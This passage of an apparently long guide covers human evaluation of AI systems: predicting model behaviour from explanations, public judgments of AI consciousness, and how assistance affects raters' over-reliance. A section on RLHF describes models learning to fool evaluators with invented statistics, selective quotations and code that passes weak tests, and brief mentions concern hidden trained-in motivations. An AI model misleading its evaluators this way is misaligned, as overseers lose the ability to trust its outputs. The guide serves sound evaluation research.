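| New kitchen | Yes | 50% | 90% |
| Quiet road | No | 50% | 50% |

The gaps between readers' beliefs and the truth add up to 1.5 before the reply (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) and 1.4 after it (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.5). By the belief misalignment formula, the reply brought readers slightly closer to the truth, because what they learned about the kitchen outweighs the false impression about the garage. A team that cares about individual deceptions should therefore score each fact separately. It might decide in advance that a reply is misleading if it moves readers at least 20 points in the wrong direction on any fact, which would include this reply because it moves them 30 points on the garage.

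The readers' beliefs can then serve as the answer key for the raters' last item. Suppose 20 of 60 test replies are misleading by this rule, and a rater marks 24 as misleading, 16 of them correctly. The rater has missed 4 misleading replies and wrongly marked 8 others, so 48 of the 60 verdicts are correct. Chance agreement would be (24/60 × 20/60) + (36/60 × 40/60) = 0.53, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.57. If that is good enough, the team can use raters alone for the remaining transcripts, without recruiting new readers for every reply. It should report "can't tell" answers separately, because dropping them would overstate the raters' accuracy.

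### Using predictions to test an explanation

Labels cover what a model has already done. An explanation usually implies something about other cases as well. If a model says it turned down a loan because the applicant's income was low, a similar applicant with a high income should have a better chance. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017 that researchers test explanations by having people predict a model's behaviour, and Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran controlled tests of this kind in 2020. The basic design has four steps:

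1. Raters see some inputs and the model's answers. One group also sees explanations, and the other doesn't.
2. Both groups get new inputs without the model's answers. They get no explanations for these, because an explanation could give the answer away.
3. They predict what the model will say.
4. The researchers compare the two groups' accuracy. The difference is the value of the explanations.

In a counterfactual simulation test, the rater sees the model's answer to one input and then predicts its answer to an edited version, such as the same loan application with a higher income. Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate the explanations, and the ratings did not predict which explanations helped.

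Studies of image classifiers show that judging what a model did and predicting what it will do can be very different tasks. Julien Colin and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), tested explanations that highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to the model. The highlights helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that confused huskies with wolves because of the background. None of the methods helped on a harder set of ordinary photographs. Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in *HIVE* (2022), asked people to judge predictions from visual explanations, and participants found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

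These studies used older classifiers, but the same problem occurs with language models. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct and whether the accompanying text helped them understand how the AI had reached those answers. When they found a reasoning text helpful, they judged the answer correctly 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent when they didn't. The helpful texts didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, because people may rate a text as more helpful once they have accepted its answer. Even so, a high helpfulness rating didn't indicate that participants were judging the answers well.

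### Do models' explanations of themselves help?

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 language models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar case, for example a patient of a different age. To compare models that are easy and hard to predict, the researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

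normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations from each of the 18 models raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 percent.

People have gained much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation of a related answer and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a normalised gain of about 5 percent. With about 700 predictions in each condition, a difference that small could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase could come from seeing the question a second time.

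In the same study, explanations improved a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. These models could decline to make a prediction, so their gains aren't directly comparable with people's. A more serious problem with replacing raters with models is that the model's predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time on the questions people answered, which is not far above chance for yes-or-no questions.

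The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that also applies to the new question. In one case, GPT-4 had mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about guaranteed school lunches. Volunteers did badly when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct guess. Mayne and colleagues' medical and employment cases may have been easier partly because they differ in only one or two listed features, which an explanation is likely to mention.

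Some of the benefit of an explanation remains even when it comes from a different model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well a language model could predict other models' answers to questions about a passage. Seeing the models' step-by-step reasoning improved its exact matches by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 for reasons the models gave after answering. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of other models by 18.2 points on average. Most of the help therefore came from information about the passage that was useful for predicting any model. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar control, swapping each explanation for one by a different model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better, but only by 2 to 4 points of normalised gain.

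Even when explanations improve predictions on average, some can mislead. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

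*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a more varied set of behaviours, which an AI agent found in real user conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30. The researchers asked language models to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour, with and without tools that read the activations of the model being studied. None of the tools improved the predictions, including a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English sentences.

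The sentences usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But for edits that changed the behaviour, the sentences explicitly stated that one caused the other only 0.6 percent of the time. A lay rater reading them would have to guess the connection, as the language models did. These tools may still be useful for other purposes, such as auditing a model for aims that someone has trained into it.

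Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model doesn't need these predictions, because they can make the edit and see what happens. The test helps show whether a kind of explanation deserves trust before people rely on it in cases that nobody can run.

### Worked example: who will leave the company?

Suppose a model predicts which employees will leave a company and explains each prediction. For one employee, the explanation is that low pay was decisive and the length of the commute hardly mattered. A team wants to know whether such explanations help people predict what the model will do.

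An engineer prepares 20 new profiles by editing ones the model has already judged, for instance by raising the salary or lengthening the commute. The engineer runs each profile 30 times and replaces any that get inconsistent answers, because nobody could predict those reliably. In half of the final set, the edit changes the model's answer. Otherwise, raters could score well by repeating the original answer every time.

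The team assigns 120 raters at random to three groups of 40. All of them see the original profiles and answers. One group gets no explanation, another gets the model's own, and the last gets explanations by a different model that gave the same answers. Everyone fills in the same form for each new profile:

| Item on the form | Example |
|---|---|
| Will the model say "leave" or "stay"? Predict its answer even if you disagree with it. | Stay |
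| How sure are you, from 50 to 100 percent? | 80 percent |
| Copy the words that helped you most, or write "none". | "Low pay was decisive" |

Suppose the groups score 62 percent without explanations, 67 percent with the other model's explanations and 70 percent with the model's own. The model's own explanations raise the score by 8 of a possible 38 points, a normalised gain of 21 percent. If individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on a difference between groups is about 4 points. The model's explanations helped on these profiles, but their 3-point lead over the other model's could be due to chance.

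The team should score confidence as well as accuracy, because an explanation can make raters overconfident without changing how often they are right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a rater gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. A rater who is right 62 percent of the time and always says 62 percent gets 0.24. If an explanation raises that rater's confidence to 90 percent and leaves accuracy unchanged, the score worsens to 0.62 × 0.01 + 0.38 × 0.81 = 0.31, which is worse than always saying 50 percent.

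Finally, the team checks the results profile by profile. If most raters who saw an explanation got a profile wrong and most of those who saw none got it right, the words the first group copied onto the form should show what misled them.

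## Judging whether a model has experiences

A team can check a prediction about a model by running the model, but no run can show whether the model feels anything, because researchers disagree about what would count as evidence. Some think consciousness depends on biology, so a system without living cells would be a poor candidate however it behaves. Supporters of global workspace theory look for a central store that makes selected information available to many specialised processes, while supporters of higher-order theories look for representations of the system's own mental states.

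Researchers can't get around this disagreement by building a model for which they already know the answer, as Anthropic did when it trained a hidden motivation into a model, because nobody knows how to build a language model that certainly has experiences. Asking the model doesn't help either. According to an article in Scientific American, chatbots' claims of consciousness aren't evidence either way. Models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so they can produce similar descriptions whether or not they feel anything.

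Nobody can calculate an error rate for lay raters or experts, because there are no known correct answers to compare their judgments with. Surveys can still measure how many people attribute consciousness to a model and what leads them to do so. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) treats this as a separate question from whether the model is conscious, since the cues that sway people may be unrelated to the properties that would make a system conscious.

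### How the wording changes the result

The best-known figure comes from a survey that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024. They asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"), and 67 percent chose a number above 1. News reports such as Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* presented this as a majority believing that chatbots are conscious. In a University of Waterloo statement, Colombatto said that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

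Counting any answer above 1 as attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT sets a very low bar, since even an answer of 2 qualifies. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) used the same scale with 410 US adults. Of these, 57 percent chose a number above 1, but the median answer was only 6. The scale also labels only its two ends, so an answer of 30 could mean that there is a 30 percent chance ChatGPT is conscious, or that it is definitely conscious to a slight degree.

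*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. Respondents estimated the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience, which the survey described as perceiving and feeling things, such as sights, pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. The median estimate was 5 percent among the public and 1 percent among the researchers. The averages were higher, at 16 and 12 percent, because a minority gave high estimates.

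Results differ when a survey asks people what they think without using a scale. In November 2026, about 17 percent of 1,344 US adults thought that some current AIs were sentient, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues found in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) that the figure was 18 percent in 2021, before ChatGPT, and about one in five in 2023. The figure stayed nearly the same over five years in which AI systems changed greatly, so the answers may reflect general attitudes to machines more than judgments about particular models.

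| Survey | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | People who answered above 1 out of 100 | 57% |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Median answer on the same scale | 6 |
| Dreksler and colleagues, public | Median probability that AI has experiences now | 5% |
| Sentience Institute, 2026 | People who think some current AIs are sentient | 17% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, public | Median confidence needed before giving AI moral consideration | 67% |

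The same person could give all of these answers. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that ChatGPT is conscious might be in the majority that considers it possible, say that no current AI is sentient, and want to be far more confident before giving ChatGPT any moral consideration.

The survey's median estimate of the chance that current AI has experiences was 5 percent, and the median threshold for giving AI moral consideration was 67 percent. Medians from two separate questions can't show that hardly anyone thinks current AI matters morally. Suppose three people put the chance of experience at 5, 5 and 40 percent, and would need 67, 90 and 30 percent before giving AI moral consideration. The medians are 5 and 67, as in the survey, yet the third person already thinks AI deserves some consideration. A survey team should ask each person both questions and count how many reach their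 own threshold.

Wording and recruitment may also affect whether specialists look more sceptical than the public. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether AI is "capable of thinking and being conscious". On a scale from 1 to 5, the practitioners averaged 2.22 and the public 1.44, so the specialists were less sceptical in this survey. But the question combines thinking with consciousness, so someone who believes that models think without being conscious has no good answer. They also recruited through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so their public sample doesn't represent any country's population.

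Even a clear question may not reveal what people believe. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that someone can call a chatbot conscious without believing it is.

### What makes a text seem conscious

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, studied which features of an AI's writing make it seem conscious to people. They had 123 South Korean adults read 99 passages by Claude 3 Opus and rate, from 1 to 5, how conscious each one made the AI seem. The participants knew that an AI had written the passages. Three researchers scored every passage on eight features, including fluency, empathy and displayed knowledge, and the team estimated how much each feature affected each participant's ratings.

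The features predicted the ratings of 82 participants. Self-reflection by the model had a clear effect on the ratings of 39 of them, and expressions of its own emotion on those of 35, mostly raising them. Displays of knowledge affected the ratings of 39, mostly lowering them. Participants differed in what they responded to, and the researchers sorted them into seven groups. Fluent writing raised the ratings in one group and lowered them in another.

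After reading 99 passages that the researchers had picked out of longer conversations, 46 percent of participants rated the overall likelihood that Claude could be conscious at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 9 percent rated it at 1. Reading these excerpts may have made them more receptive. Almost all had a university degree. Those who knew more about language models tended to give higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.34, so teaching raters how these models work wouldn't necessarily make them more sceptical.

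Developers can add or remove most of these cues. A team can test how much the cues matter by having one model answer the same questions twice, once when it is allowed to talk about feelings and once when it is told not to. If the ratings differ, raters are responding to the wording, and their judgments are a poor guide to whether the model has experiences.

### Splitting the question into indicators

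Nobody can verify an experience claim as a whole, but people can check some of the facts that theories of consciousness rely on. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, divided the question into 206 indicators, such as whether a system has consistent preferences. Their method has four steps:

1. Experts estimate the probability that a system has each indicator.
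2. A statistical model uses these estimates to judge whether the system has 20 broader features, such as intelligence and attention.
3. It then calculates a probability of consciousness under each of 13 "stances", which include scientific theories and informal views, such as judging a system by how much it seems like a person.
4. The researchers average the 13 results, giving more weight to stances that a panel of consciousness experts found plausible.

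In the third step, each feature changes the odds of consciousness according to a likelihood ratio:

P(feature | conscious) / P(feature | not conscious)

A ratio of 8 means that, according to the stance, the feature is eight times as likely in a conscious system as in one that isn't conscious. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. Every system starts with a one in six probability of being conscious.

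| System | Combined result | Range across stances |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.82 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s | 0.006 | Up to 0.03 |

Shiller and colleagues warn against reading the 0.08 as an 8 percent chance that these models were conscious, because it depends heavily on the starting probability. They started from one in six partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. Under the stance most favourable to language models, the evidence raised the probability from one in six to 0.57, which multiplies the odds by about 6.6. Under the same stance, a starting probability of 1 percent would rise to about 6 percent, and 50 percent would rise to about 87 percent.

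The researchers have more confidence in the comparisons. The combined evidence counted against consciousness in language models, though much less strongly than it did for ELIZA, and it counted in favour of consciousness in chickens. These results don't cover reasoning models released since then.

### Which indicators a layperson could judge

Shiller and colleagues relied on experts for most indicators, but lay raters could judge some. The table also includes the central store from global workspace theory, to show what answering an architectural question requires.

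| Property | What a rater needs | Can a lay rater judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consists mainly of carbon-based molecules | Common knowledge | Yes |
| Responds differently to similar prompts in different contexts | Transcripts of repeated runs | Yes |
| Solves unfamiliar visual puzzles | Test results | Yes |
| Consistently prefers certain activities | Transcripts of many choices, and a definition of "prefer" | Partly |
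| Represents itself differently from other things | Evidence about its internal activity | No |
| Has a central store that shares information widely | Knowledge of its architecture | No |

A lay rater can count how often a model chooses to write poetry instead of filling in a spreadsheet. But whether a steady pattern of choices counts as a preference depends on what a preference is, and experts disagree about that. An expert who doubts that machines can be conscious may be slower to call the pattern a preference. That judgment would then assume part of the conclusion it is meant to support.

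Using only the indicators that lay raters can judge would also bias the result. Language models did best under the two stances that rely on observable behaviour (cognitive complexity and resemblance to a person). They did worse under stances that require a particular architecture, and the stance based on similarity to living things gave one of the lowest results. A team that scored only visible behaviour would therefore favour the stances under which language models do best, without having decided that those stances were right.

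Even perfect answers to all 206 indicators wouldn't settle whether a model has experiences, because the result also depends on which stance on consciousness a person accepts. The combined result was 0.08 with both equal weights and the experts' weights, but the biological stance alone gave 0.02 and cognitive complexity alone gave 0.57. The average also leaves out some theories, such as panpsychism, which holds that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world.

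Shiller and colleagues had no known answers to test their method against, so they checked whether its results looked sensible for familiar systems and for each stance, and whether the results pointed the same way after changes to the starting probabilities and the strength of the evidence. The method ranked humans high and ELIZA low, as it should, but nearly everyone agrees about those cases, so they can't show which stance is right about language models. The data are also thin, since sixteen experts assessed the language models and only six of them answered every question.

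### How much lay opinion should count

Lay people have no special authority on whether a model has experiences, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that they respond to cues developers control. But it isn't clear that experts have much more authority. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that "the experts do not know, and you do not know". Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, treats expert opinion as the best available stand-in for the truth, but notes that people may disagree about whether the relevant experts are philosophers, neuroscientists or AI researchers.

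Some philosophers take the everyday response to AI more seriously. In an essay for Closer To Truth, Shevlin asks whether sophisticated behaviour should lead researchers to revise their theories of consciousness. Everyday judgments already play some part in testing those theories, since Shiller and colleagues checked their method against what people believe about humans and chickens. But seeming conscious is much weaker evidence of consciousness in a chatbot than in a chicken, because language models learn their behaviour from human descriptions of feelings.

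Lay opinion matters for policy even if it is wrong about the facts. Caviola expects public beliefs to influence regulation, consumer demand and decisions about rights. People who wrongly believe AI is sentient might oppose safety training as a form of brainwashing, and people who wrongly deny it might allow suffering on an enormous scale. Policy also involves values, and technical knowledge gives AI researchers no special authority on those. Dreksler and colleagues found that 41 percent of the public, but only 17 percent of AI researchers, agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience.

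Many survey questions about policy are hypothetical. In 2026, 64 percent of the Sentience Institute's respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, down from 75 percent in 2021. Someone who is certain that no AI is sentient could still agree, so the figure doesn't show how people want companies to treat today's models.

Believing that a model is conscious doesn't necessarily make people rely on it more. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to guess which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then offered them advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they didn't follow its advice more often. People who rated it as more intelligent did follow its advice more often. A developer worried about over-reliance would learn more by asking users how intelligent they think the model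 is than by asking whether it is conscious.

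## Giving raters help without steering them

It often makes sense for raters to follow a capable model's advice, because the model may know more than they do. But a rater who simply repeats the model's verdict hasn't checked it. Raters also risk over-reliance, which means doing worse with an assistant than alone when the assistant is wrong.

A rater who sees the verdict first may accept it and then read the evidence as support. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two tendencies that contribute to this. Automation bias is assuming that a machine's answer is correct and paying too little attention to signs that it isn't. Confirmation bias is favouring information that fits what one already believes.

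An assistant can show raters several kinds of help. For the sentence "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C", they could look like this:

| Help | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw evidence | A quotation from a food database: 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g |
| Reasoning | Adults need 40 mg a day, so 100 g of strawberries is enough |
| Verdict | "Accurate" |
| Confidence score | 95 percent |
| Critique | "No source says how much a normal portion weighs" |

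### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared most of these in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the answer key. Then 475 people recruited through Prolific judged the sentences, using their own online research.

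The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence score was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

| Who judged | % correct |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1 |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6 |
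| AI | 87.7 |
| AI, with unsure cases sent to raters | 89.3 |
| AI, with unsure cases sent to raters who saw search results and quotations | 91.3 |

(The paper's appendix gives 84.7 percent for the majority vote.)

The AI was more accurate overall than the raters' majority vote, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5 percent of the time and the raters 71.3 percent. The researchers therefore used the raters' verdict on those sentences and kept the AI's verdict on the rest. This produced about 30 more correct verdicts than using the AI alone, which raised accuracy on the whole set by 1.6 percentage points.

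Routing works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people don't fail on the same cases. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the sentences they tested it on, so the gain could be smaller on new sentences.

How certain a model sounds is a poor substitute for a measured score. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to include phrases such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in their answers to exam questions. Across five languages, about 15 percent of the answers that GPT-4o worded with near-certainty were wrong, compared with 49 percent for a small Llama model. Current models may be better calibrated, but a team should check this on questions with known answers before using a model's wording to route cases.

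### Why quotations helped and verdicts misled

Jain and colleagues next tested what to show people when the AI is unsure. They used ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | % correct when the AI was right | % correct when the AI was wrong | % correct overall |
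|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

The 45 percent follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5 percent. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict together helped them most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made raters worse when the AI was wrong. A verdict alone had a smaller effect that could have been chance, but that doesn't prove that showing only a verdict is safe. These effects appeared even though the researchers repeatedly warned raters that the AI could be mistaken.

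This is probably because quotations leave raters to draw their own conclusions. A quotation can be accurate and relevant even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, so a careful reader can still reach the right one. When raters see the AI's reasoning, the conclusion is already drawn for them, and they have less cause to go back to the source. The confidence score may have added to the problem because it could never fall below 50 percent, so it always favoured the AI's verdict.

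The evidence that verdicts with reasoning cause harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The harm had a p-value below 0.001. The overall benefit of quotations had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006.

A team that tested these displays on easy cases might choose the wrong one. If the table's scores for right and wrong advice held everywhere, raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict would be more accurate than raters who saw only quotations once the AI was right more than about 74 percent of the time. But above about 76 percent, the AI's verdict alone would be more accurate than the raters who saw it. Showing raters the verdict would therefore be the best option only when the AI was right between about 74 and 76 percent of the time.

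Some explanations help people catch mistakes. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, had factory workers at Siemens inspect pictures of electronic products using an AI's quality score. Some also saw a heatmap showing where the AI located a possible fault. Workers who saw the heatmap overruled 96.9 percent of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 86.4 percent for those who saw only the score. A worker can look at the marked spot, compare it with a picture of a faultless product and see whether a part is missing.

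Heatmaps on chest X-rays also made radiologists more accurate overall, but the radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts (50.8 percent, compared with 57.7 percent without heatmaps). It is probably harder to tell from the marked spot on an X-ray whether the AI is right. The people tested were experts at their own jobs, so lay raters might benefit less from either kind of heatmap.

### When practice replaces help

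Jain and colleagues ran a third round with the same pool of raters, who now had more experience. The raters' individual unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. On the 280 hard sentences, unaided raters now scored 74.1 percent, and quotations no longer made a clear difference. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, scored 70.0 percent, worse than unaided raters.

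Practised raters had probably learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's quotations gave them little new information, but its verdicts could still mislead them.

Practice could also account for much of the apparent gain from quotations in the 91.3 percent result. The researchers had opened that run to everyone who had taken part before, so it may have included more experienced raters than the run that produced 89.3 percent. In the third round, routing did about as well with unaided raters (90.3 percent) as with raters who saw quotations (90.5 percent).

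### Critiques written by models

A critique points out possible flaws and leaves the rater to decide whether they matter. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in code. According to a summary by Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it didn't outperform CriticGPT alone.

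Critics can also steer raters by inventing problems, and critics that list more flaws tend to invent more. Critiques are therefore safest when they name something the rater can check. For example, a rater can test the claim that a program crashes on an empty list, but has to accept or reject the claim that its logic seems fragile without a test.

An AI critic may miss flaws in technical claims. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of machine-learning experiment designs that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many flaws, and the order of the two designs affected their choices. They also favoured specific, conventional-looking procedures even when these contained the flaw. If an AI critic finds nothing wrong with an interpretability experiment, a lay rater shouldn't take that as evidence that the experiment is sound.

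### Models trained to win approval

Developers often use raters' verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce outputs that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argued that this can teach models to be convincing instead of correct.

Researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

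| Task and what training rewarded | Evaluators' error rate before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted approval from people judging similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, although the models were hardly more accurate. On reading tasks, the models had become better at defending wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed the full set of tests.

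A later reply considerably weakens this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and its reward easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading people. The evaluators did make the mistakes that Wen and colleagues recorded, so the study is still useful for seeing how a text can fool people, but its error rates are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training.

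Invented quotations are a problem for any display that relies on evidence. Jain and colleagues had a program check that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results. This check doesn't prevent selective quotation, so raters also need a link to the full source and enough time to read the text around the quoted lines.

### Asking for a judgment first

A team can also choose when to show raters advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people on Mechanical Turk to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI misidentified this ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In some versions of the task, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they saw the advice only after giving a first answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

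When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the three designs that slowed people down, combined. They identified the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those three designs. People without any AI identified it 49 percent of the time, so slowing people down reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained.

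Across all meals, the two approaches scored about the same (56 and 57 percent), which implies that the slower designs lowered scores by a few points when the AI was right. The researchers found no clear difference among the three slower designs. Answering first has the practical advantage of recording what the rater thought before seeing any advice.

Evidence may help raters less when they already know the verdict. In one of Recchia and colleagues' studies, people saw a model's answers, researched them online, and became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

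### Keeping "I don't know" available

Advice also affects whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. Without AI, participants declined to answer 36 percent of the questions in the first experiment and 44 percent in the second. When they could consult the AI, they declined only 6 and 3 percent.

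When people earned no bonus for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5 percent without AI to 9.2 percent with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. People declined about as rarely when they had to request the advice as when it appeared automatically, so a help button offers little protection.

Financial incentives helped somewhat. When people earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they followed the AI less and got more answers right. They still declined no more than 8 percent of questions with AI, compared with 21 to 41 percent without it. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for scoring at least 80 percent, but this didn't reduce over-reliance.

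People would have good reason to answer more often if the AI were usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test that case. The fall in correct answers is more worrying, because it means some people gave up answers they would have got right.

### A procedure for assisted rating

1. **Decide which cases need people.** Compare raters with the AI at each level of measured confidence, using items with known answers. Choose the threshold on one batch and test it on another.
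2. **Collect a first judgment.** Include "can't tell" as an answer, and don't penalise raters for choosing it.
3. **Show evidence.** Give quotations that a program has matched to their source, with links to the full text. Include evidence against the claim as well as for it.
4. **Withhold conclusions.** Leave out the AI's verdict, its confidence score and any reasoning that leads to a verdict. If raters see critiques, limit these to flaws they can check themselves.
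5. **Collect a second judgment.** Ask which piece of evidence changed the rater's mind, if any did.
6. **Plant wrong advice.** Use it to measure over-reliance before the real work starts and at intervals afterwards.
7. **Test again as raters gain experience.** Remove help that no longer improves their accuracy.

### Measuring over-reliance with planted wrong advice

Raters' overall accuracy can hide over-reliance on the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the sandwiching data from Bowman and colleagues and found that people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to get the exam questions right. They suggest that some participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. Someone who does this can score higher than both the model alone and their own unaided attempt without being able to spot the model's mistakes.

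In a new experiment, Recchia and colleagues used specialist questions that the model answered correctly 75 percent of the time. After talking to the model, people scored 71 percent, so they would have scored higher by copying all its answers.

The team can test raters directly on the cases that matter by planting wrong advice. The best source is the assistant's past mistakes on items with known answers, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot. If raters see only evidence, the team plants the quotations the assistant gathered on a run where it reached the wrong verdict. Wrong advice should be about as common as in the real work, since raters who see mistakes too often will grow suspicious. The team should tell raters in advance that some of the help will be wrong, and give them the right answers afterwards.

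Suppose a team randomly assigns 90 raters to three groups of 30. Everyone judges the same 40 items, and the help is wrong for ten of them.

| Group | % correct on the 10 items with wrong help | % correct on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 64 | 70 |
| Quotations | 62 | 78 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 47 | 86 |

Over-reliance is the unaided group's score minus the assisted group's score on the ten items. It is 17 points with the verdict and 2 points with quotations alone. If individual scores on these items have a standard deviation of 16 points, the margin of error on each difference is about 8 points. The verdict therefore lowered scores, while the effect of the quotations could be anything from a 6-point gain to a 10-point loss. Before calling the quotations safe, the team needs more raters, and more items in case these ten are unusual.

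The team also uses the first judgments to count how many of the raters who were initially right switched to the wrong answer after seeing wrong help. It should compare this with how many unaided raters switch when asked twice, because some people change their minds without any advice.

### What counts as evidence about a model's internals

Any reader can understand a quotation about vitamin C, but an engineer has to turn a list of activations into examples or comparisons that a lay rater can judge.

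| Claim | What to show | What to withhold |
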